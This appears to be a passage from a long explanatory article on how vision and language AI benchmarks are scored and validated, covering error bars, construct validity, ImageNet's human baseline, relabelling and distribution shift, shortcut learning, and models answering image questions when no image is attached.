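# Measuring progress in vision and language AI, and comparing it with what people expect

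## What a benchmark score is and what it can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now describe photographs, read charts and hold conversations, and researchers usually measure how well they do these things with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare one system with another. Most of the systems tested are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own, or vision-language models, which also take images and answer in text. A company that releases a new model publishes a table of its scores beside those of its competitors. The European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses a systemic risk. Most people never see these tables. They judge AI by demonstrations, headlines and what happened the last time they used it, so their impressions may not match the scores.

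AI researchers adopted benchmarks after a series of projects fell far short of what they had promised. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the example of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1966 asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency that had funded much of this work, wanted to know whether it was making progress. It had everyone work on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and an evaluator scored the results on unseen data. The best-known early example of a benchmark is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Current methods identify about 99.87% of them correctly, so researchers now learn little from running it.

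### From a set of questions to a percentage

In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% on a test named GPQA, and presented the score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel explained what was behind the score in a talk on AI testing, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and the 87% is for a selection of 198 of them called GPQA Diamond. The test's makers wanted material for studying how people might supervise systems that know more than they do, rather than to measure reasoning.

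The evaluator who puts a benchmark's questions to a model chooses the wording of the prompt, the form the answer must take and the number of attempts. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critiques, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission cite evidence that even subtle changes in wording or format can shift the results. A model also generates text partly at random, so it may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next.

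Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade because a program only has to compare letters. Other scoring rules can give odd results. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, gives each picture one label out of 1,000 and allows a system five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. Another system, shown a dog on a street, guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, and gets no marks, though every guess is sensible. People or other language models grade answers that are paragraphs long, and they also make mistakes.

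Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and the score is the average, so 87% on GPQA Diamond means about 172 of 198 questions were answered correctly. The score doesn't show which questions those were. A model could get 87% by doing about equally well in all three sciences the test covers, or by being nearly perfect in two and weak in the third.

A percentage score means little without knowing what guessing would score. Guessing gets 25% on average when each question has four options, so a score of 87% is (87 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 83%, of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Scores are also usually compared with a human baseline, which is the score of specified people on the same test under stated conditions. A claim that a model is "better than humans" therefore means only that it scored higher than those people did on those questions under those conditions. Salaudeen,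 Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that the people who took GPQA had a time limit, which may have added a difficulty unrelated to science.

### How large a lead has to be

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and scores 80%. The makers of the test could have written a different 500 questions of the same kind, and the score would then have come out a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the textbook formula for how much. With p for the score and n for the number of questions, the standard error is

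√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Intervals made like this capture the model's true rate, over all questions of that kind, about 95 times in 100.

Suppose a second model scores 82%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Combining this with the first model's standard error gives a standard error for the difference of √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The second model's lead is therefore 2 points, give or take 4.9, so it might really be about 3 points worse.

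When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. This is more precise because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of the 500 questions, with the rival right on 45 and the first model right on 35. That ten-question difference accounts for the whole two-point lead, but 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about three times in ten. At the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 1,500 questions to distinguish a two-point lead from chance, or about 3,000 using only the two overall scores.

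Real tests are often less precise than this because many of their questions are related. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each given in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on MGSM nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses another problem, which arises when many models are compared. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the usual threshold about two of those pairs will show a "significant" difference even if all ten models are equally good.

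Practice has been slow to catch up. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reports that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would raise the 1.8 points above to between 3 and 4.5. Large gaps are still clear after such a correction, so a model that scores 87% on GPQA is better at GPQA than one that scores 60%.

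Small gaps matter because leading systems tend to have similar scores near the top of a test, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computed exp(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are equal and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than its standard error. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older tests were saturated more often than newer ones.

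The count of "nearly half" depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions in a test. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. This treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22. When they used the number itself, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count. They also found that keeping the questions private gave little protection, though only four of the 60 tests were private.

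Saturation is different from human-level performance, since systems can all pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another. Saturation is also not always a problem, because if the test was good, the task may be solved, as with digit recognition.

### Performance, capability and usefulness

The 87% is a measure of performance on a test. Graduate-level reasoning is a capability, meaning what a system can do across a class of tasks, which people infer from its performance on some of them. Whether the model is useful to a working chemist is a separate question that depends on the chemist, the software around the model and what happens to its errors. Reuel lists claims that different readers might base on the same score: that the model reasons like a graduate student, that it can write a research paper, and that it can help with school homework. These claims go beyond the evidence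 by different amounts.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how easily people can overlook the gap between a test result and a broader claim. One study finds that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. Another finds that a firm's lawyers produce good memos when they check drafts from an AI product. Both studies may be sound, and both concern "legal work", but the first does not support the second because the systems, tasks and people differ. Reynolds also recalls that vendors once advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or invented content, because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The vendors relied on a design rather than a score, but they made the same kind of unsupported inference.

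Psychologists have worried about the validity of such steps for most of a century. Salaudeen and colleagues adopt the view that validity is a property of a particular claim drawn from a test's results, not of the test itself. They distinguish several kinds of validity, and three matter most here.

Eriksson and colleagues retell a case in which all three kinds of validity failed at once. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with high accuracy. But in most of the training images with a collapsed lung, the patient already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the program had learned to find the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Content validity is whether the test covers the cases that the claim is about, and untreated patients,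 who most need to be found, were a minority of the positive cases. Criterion validity is agreement between the score and some outside standard, such as correct diagnoses in new patients, which the high score predicted poorly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and this test measured the detection of tubes instead of collapsed lungs.

GPQA has had no such scandal, and the verdict on it is more mixed. Salaudeen and colleagues assess it using the evidence in the paper that introduced the test. They think its content supports a claim about answering multiple-choice questions in three sciences, since experts wrote the questions and experts do better on them than outsiders. For a claim about scientific question-answering in general, they would want criterion validity, such as a correlation with real graduate examinations, which that paper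 doesn't provide. It is also unclear how far a high score reflects reasoning rather than knowledge and memory. To support a claim about reasoning, researchers would have to show that GPQA scores rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests, and do not merely follow scores on tests of recall.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common such gaps are. They began with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new test or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded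 what the test was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it was scored and what the paper claimed. Reviewers repeated this process for 46 randomly chosen papers. Agreement between the two rounds averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is middling, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

Problems with benchmarks often start with the definition of what they measure. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which leaves about four papers in ten with a definition that most of the field would accept. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports that around half of benchmarks lack a clear definition, which conflates missing definitions with contested ones. Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks.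 About 27% chose questions at least partly for convenience, and 38.2% reused earlier benchmarks or human examinations. Reuse can mislead subtly. For example, candidates sit the American mathematics competition AIME without calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers, and a model's score on them doesn't show how well it handles large ones.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and Messing's finding suggests that this problem continued after the review. Just 53.4% gave any evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to.

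Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent it.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim to validity.

They try the list out on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. GSM8K does well on definition, original material and sample size. But it mixes reading comprehension with reasoning and has no error analysis, and models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that treating it as a test of logical reasoning goes further than it can support.

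The review covers conference papers, so it may miss tests that companies publish themselves, and it gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer reports. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, who wrote the review, are fairly cheerful about the result. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, they attribute much of the problem to ambition. Ten years ago evaluators measured the recognition of handwritten digits, but now they try to measure "reasoning" and "harmlessness", and the methods have not yet caught up.

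### Whether validity needs a theory of abilities

Researchers in this literature all agree that a score alone is not enough, but they disagree about what to add to it. On the argument-based view, which comes from the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, the evaluator should state the claim, list the assumptions that lead from the score to the claim, look for evidence on each assumption, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow this procedure with ImageNet, and Reynolds also builds on it.

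Freiesleben (2026), who has used this approach, argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that it leaves out the hard part for abilities like reasoning, which is defining them. Without a definition of reasoning, no list of assumptions will show that a test measures it. The paper's remedy is to define an ability by its place in a nomological network, a map of its relations to particular tasks and to other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this idea in 1955. In one such map, drawn from a standard theory of human cognition, reasoning includes tasks like continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. It should correlate with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. An evaluator would write a test for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across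 many models whether the correlations match the map.

Test results sometimes don't fit the map of human abilities. Some studies suggest that language models reason well but have poor working memory, a combination that is hard to reconcile with the map. Either the tests or the map must be wrong. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, but concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell. A deeper objection is that the map describes people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Freiesleben answers that readers will take the word "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the developers intend, so a technical definition should start with that sense and be open to revision.

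A third school, the psychologist Denny Borsboom's, is stricter than either because it requires that the ability exist in the test-taker and cause the score. Freiesleben thinks no one can show this for a language model, since research on models' internals has so far tied mechanisms mainly to narrow behaviours such as addition.

Reynolds objects that even a perfect network would leave the practical steps undone. It might establish that a score reflects reasoning without showing whether lawyers catch the product's mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a test that reliably predicts a useful result can be valid for that purpose even while experts disagree about the ability behind it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, are closer to Freiesleben, and criticize researchers for going straight from a vague concept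 to a test without first defining the concept precisely.

Much of the disagreement goes away once people specify what a score is supposed to show. Someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that the score predicts correct tax forms, but doesn't need a theory of reasoning. A company that presents a score as a measure of reasoning is making a claim about an ability, and Freiesleben's demand is hard to refuse in that case.

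### Three meanings of public expectation

Those labels reach people who will never read the test questions. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers from the *Measurement to Meaning* team, warns that narrow tests give the public a limited and potentially misleading idea of what AI can do. "What the public expects of AI" can mean three things, and each needs to be compared with the evidence separately.

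What people expect of AI can mean their beliefs about the present, their forecasts, or their attitudes. A belief about the present, such as that a chatbot can read a chest X-ray, is true or false today, and a test can check it if the test is valid for that claim. A forecast, such as that AI will read X-rays better than radiologists by 2030, can't be checked until that date, and it must describe the task exactly enough for someone to settle the matter then. Attitudes include hope, worry, and a wish for AI development to slow down. Evidence may change an attitude, but no score can show it to be false. The same person can, without contradiction, believe that AI reads X-rays badly now, forecast that it will soon read them well, and dislike the prospect. A poll in which most people say they are worried about AI is therefore not evidence that they overrate it.

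## Whether image recognition carries over to new photographs

The belief that computers recognise objects better than people do can be tested, and it comes largely from a single benchmark, ImageNet. The full collection contains more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest on 1,000 categories that ImageNet's makers ran from 2010. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures and submitted guesses for 100,000 others, whose labels the organisers kept secret.

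The contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of pictures where none of a program's five guesses matches the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph may show several things. For example, a picture labelled "desk" may also show a keyboard and a monitor. Top-1 accuracy, which researchers quote more often today, counts only the first guess.

The winner in 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, lowered the winning error to 16.4%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, whereas earlier entries relied on visual features that people had designed. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

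### The human score of 5.1%

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). This was below the published human error of 5.1%, so the team could claim the first result better than a human's in this contest.

The 5.1% human error rate came from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute. Russakovsky and colleagues had built a web page that showed each test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each category. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, in nearly half the cases because the annotator did not think of the right category. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 5.8% of those 258 pictures wrong, about half the second annotator's error rate. If that annotator had been the baseline, a machine would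 have beaten humans a year earlier.

Even against the first annotator, the margin in 2015 was too small to mean much. By the usual standard error formula, the annotator's 5.1% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%, and the Microsoft team's 4.94% is well inside it. That result came from six networks combined, and the team's best single network had an error rate of 5.71%.

People and programs also made errors on different pictures. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog, and confusions between similar animals made up 37% of the first annotator's errors. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds, but it missed small or thin objects, such as the sunglasses on a standing person, and photo filters caused it to make errors. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

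### What relabelling changed

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) rechecked ImageNet's labels in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three people marked as right or wrong each of the 182,597 different first guesses that 72 models had made on about 40,000 pictures. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and asked a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. About a fifth of the pictures had more than one right answer. When any right answer counted, the typical model scored 8.9 points above its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below its top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy is higher because it allows five guesses, so a model can name all five of ImageNet's turtles and be marked right without telling them apart.

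Five of the researchers then trained for two months and took the test. The best of them, who had never seen the pictures, scored 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the best model. All five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than animals, the best person scored above 99% and the best model 95%. Five vision researchers with a 400-page guide don't represent typical people, but their results contradict the 2015 claim.

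Relabelling also shows that many of the mistakes counted against models were not clear mistakes, and that some of their recent gains may not reflect better recognition. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 apparent mistakes of a leading model on 20,000 pictures, and dismissed 298 because the guess was right or unclear or the label was at fault. About 40% of the remaining 378 were blunders that most people would not make. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found that recent gains shrank substantially when they scored models against new labels, which suggests that models had improved partly by learning the old labellers' habits.

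*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of this. Seven trained annotators relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures, the publicly labelled set that researchers use for most comparisons. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Without those pictures, about 8.6% of the labels are still wrong, so a program that recognised everything perfectly could score at most 91.4% against the original labels. It would score less in practice, because it would have to guess which of several visible objects the original labellers had picked. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, scores 91.3%.

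### New pictures by the old method

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures instead of relabelling the old ones. They followed the original method as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, gave the original instructions to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting test, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures. Models' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. That model's top-5 accuracy fell by 6 points, which equals about five years of progress.

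Bad luck in the draw can't explain a drop of that size, since 10,000 pictures fix a score to within about a point. The conventional explanation is that years of tuning have fitted models to the old test pictures. If that were right, later models should have gained less on new pictures than on old ones, but Recht and colleagues found that they gained slightly more. With accuracies in per cent, the models lay close to the line

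new = 1.11 × old − 20.2.

The most likely cause was therefore how the pictures were chosen. Mechanical Turk workers had looked at each candidate picture and said whether it belonged to a given category. Recht and colleagues chose the ImageNetV2 pictures so that workers said yes to them as often as to the original pictures. When they instead took the pictures with the most yes votes, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test and 14 points higher than on ImageNetV2, although both new sets had correct labels.

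The matching was also flawed. About ten workers voted on each picture, so an unclear picture sometimes got a high count by luck, and the "matched" set ended up less clear than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and could explain all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an average drop of 11.7. The gap also depends on pictures with several valid labels, which make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and found that the gap narrowed substantially when they took every valid label into account.

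Shankar and colleagues also gave both sets of pictures to their five participants and accepted any valid label, which makes it possible to check whether the drop is a fault of the test, as these corrections might suggest.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (standard network) | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| FixRes (trained on a billion Instagram pictures) | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |
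| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |

Each score comes from about 1,000 pictures. With that many pictures, chance could explain the changes in people's scores but not the drops in the models' scores, so the new pictures were harder only for the models.

### Chairs on their sides

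ImageNetV2 was a mild test because its photographs were still ones that people had composed and thought worth posting. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, although most of the objects were centred and in full view.

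Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the pictures also showed other objects, and ran the models on the target object alone. This recovered about 10 to 15 points of the lost accuracy, but Borji concluded that their accuracy still fell drastically. Wrong labels explain much less of the loss, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures they checked, or about 2%, are mislabelled.

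A likely reason for the rest is shortcut learning, in which a program relies on a clue that happens to go with the right answer in its training and test pictures, as the chest drain went with collapsed lungs. In the best-known demonstration, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered photographs so that the outline came from one thing and the surface texture from another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always classified these pictures by outline, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. The team then trained a network of the same design on pictures repainted in random styles, so that texture was no longer a guide, and it relied much more on shape. The bias toward texture therefore came largely from the training pictures.

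Models also use backgrounds as a shortcut. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the contest's best entries named very large things, such as mosques and boathouses, about as well as merely large ones, such as killer whales, but located them correctly only 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the large ones. This suggests that the entries used the setting to name the very large things. Vasudevan and colleagues traced 13.8% of their model's real mistakes to associations between an object and what usually appears around it. In one case, the model answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. Models that take questions along with images have another shortcut, because the wording of a question can reveal its answer.

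Shortcuts are hard to find with the usual tests because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same clues. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) adds that people don't notice some of these clues.

### Effective robustness

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is later given. A model that scores high on shifted pictures may be better at recognising all pictures, rather than less affected by the shift. Effective robustness accounts for this by taking the model's accuracy on the shifted data and subtracting the accuracy predicted from its standard test score.

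The line from ImageNetV2 can be used to predict a model's score on the new pictures. Suppose model A scores 80% on ImageNet. Its predicted score on the new pictures is 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%. If it actually scores 73%, its effective robustness is the difference, 4.4 points. Model B scores 85% on ImageNet, so its predicted score is 74.2%, and it actually scores 74%. Model B is more accurate than model A on the new pictures, but its effective robustness is about zero.

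Recht and colleagues give a simple model of why such lines appear. Each program has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty t, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Inverting Φ gives a quantity that rises linearly with s. If two tests differ only in μ and σ, programs plotted on that scale will therefore fall on a straight line. In this model, greater skill alone would not put a program above the line.

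Until about 2020 there was little sign of that on ImageNetV2. FixRes had learned from roughly a thousand times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, and its accuracy still fell by 5.9 points. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from some 400 million pictures with text from the web, and it classifies a picture by finding the category name that fits it best. It matched a standard network on ImageNet without training on it, and did far better than that network on sketches, artistic renderings and ObjectNet. Its advantage on ImageNetV2 was smaller.

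Later experiments varied the pictures and the training with text separately, and their results suggest that the robustness comes mostly from the variety of the pictures. For a network trained on thousands of sketches from the web, another sketch isn't much of a shift, so part of what looks like better generalisation is wider coverage. That still helps a user whose pictures resemble something on the web, but it gives little reason to expect good results on pictures that don't.

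### Chat models on the same pictures

Most people who use AI to interpret images now use chat models, which were not designed for ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues tested three, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4's first guess was correct for 77.6% of pictures, compared with 91.4% for EVA-02.

The measured size of such a gap depends on the labels and on how the evaluator puts the question. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) that the older GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 13.7 points on the original labels for 625 categories and by 7.7 on corrected ones. Another chat model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 43% when it had to choose from the full list of categories and any answer outside the list counted as wrong, but 62% when it could answer freely and a program matched its words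 to the nearest category.

Chat models seem less sensitive to some shifts. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 pictures in which the object was a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points lower on these than on single-object pictures generally, while EfficientNetV2, which learned from ImageNet's labels, scored 9.8 points lower. With 410 pictures, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so GPT-5.4's true drop in accuracy could be zero. But a model with a smaller drop isn't necessarily the better choice for such pictures. EVA-02 got 87% of the imitations right, and GPT-5.4 got only 76%.

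Removing the background had a larger effect. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each picture tightly around an object, EVA-02's score fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Google's Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, which left it slightly ahead of EVA-02. They think EVA-02 lost more because networks like it were trained on whole photographs, while chat models were trained on more varied material.

Models that learn from the web may already have seen the images in the classic shift tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still relies on ImageNetV2 and on collections of sketches and unusual photographs that have been online for years. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this problem and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that people could recognise copies in training data. Current models may also face larger shifts than these tests cover. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026),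 an overview of the field, warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, documents, screenshots and unusual lighting.

### What the rankings preserve

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a book on benchmarks, has called them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Hardt says they drove progress anyway because models often keep their ranking when the data changes, even when their scores change.

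Every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test, but the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, for example, was in 64th place on both. Models that scored higher on ImageNet also tended to score higher on ObjectNet. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen went further with ImageNot, a collection as large as ImageNet but with different categories and much noisier labels. They retrained well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

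This supports the claim that image recognition improved greatly after 2012, and that AlexNet and its successors were real advances rather than products of one set of photographs. It also means that an engineer choosing between two network designs could reasonably trust a large difference in their ImageNet scores, though small differences are less reliable. The model that ranked fourth on ImageNet ranked first on ImageNetV2, and the ImageNet leader dropped to third.

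A ranking doesn't show how often a model will be wrong. A hospital that wants to know how many tumours a program will miss has to test the program on its own scans. Rankings are also less dependable when they compare models that learned in different ways, as Gemma 4 and EVA-02 did. People and machines differ more than any two networks do, and their order changed on the new photographs. FixRes scored higher than two of the five people on the original ImageNet pictures but lower than all five on the new ones.

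## Questions about images that can be answered without looking

In visual question answering, a model gets a picture and a written question about it, such as "What colour is the bus?" Many of the visual scores AI companies now publish come from tests of this kind. A model can sometimes use the wording of a question to answer it without looking at the picture.

If the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is yes, a program that always answers yes will score well on them. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, recount how Yash Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models trained on a popular set of questions about images often answered correctly from the text alone. Goyal's team responded by pairing each question with two similar pictures that have different answers, so that giving the same answer for both fails on at least one. A year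 later, Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues made the common answers in the test questions different from those in the training questions, and showed that models still relied heavily on the usual answer.

Today's models can draw on much more than the usual answer to a question, because they are built on language models trained on a large part of the web.

### Describing pictures that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models with no image attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if they had an image more than 60% of the time on average, with no sign of doubt. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify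 the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

How often models produce mirages depends on the set-up. When the researchers added an ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models produced them 90 to 100% of the time. The companies' chat websites produced fewer than the programming interfaces used in the study, until the researchers put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question. Few people would type that after a failed upload, but software that passes images to a model might add it automatically.

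In medicine, the invented images tended to show disease. For each of five kinds of medical image, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times, falsely saying that an image was attached. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common.

### The mirage score

An invented picture is a fault whatever the answer, but it also distorts measurement when the answer is right. Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on medicine generally. MMMU-Pro consists of college exam questions, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos. The researchers then computed a mirage score for each model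 on each test:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

The models' average mirage scores were between 70 and 80%. The averages for the six tests ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical tests toward the top. Asadi and colleagues attribute the high medical scores to the difficulty of writing expert questions and to the role of statistics in medicine, where some diagnoses are much more likely than others.

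The ratio also counts lucky guesses. The 430 VQA-RAD questions they used all have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scores 75% with the images, random guessing would give a mirage score of 50/75, or 67%. A high mirage score also doesn't show that a model ignored the images when it had them. A doctor may be able to guess a diagnosis from the patient's history and still look at the scan.

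The wording of the request also affects how accurately a model answers without the image. To find questions that don't need the picture, benchmark makers usually tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 when the omission wasn't mentioned, worse in five and equally well in two, a split that would very rarely occur by chance. They infer that the model works in two different ways, and that when it proceeds as though an image were present, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. A more ordinary explanation is that asking for a guess leads the model to reason less carefully. Either way, the usual check misses some of the questions that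 a model can answer without looking.

### MMMU-Pro without its images

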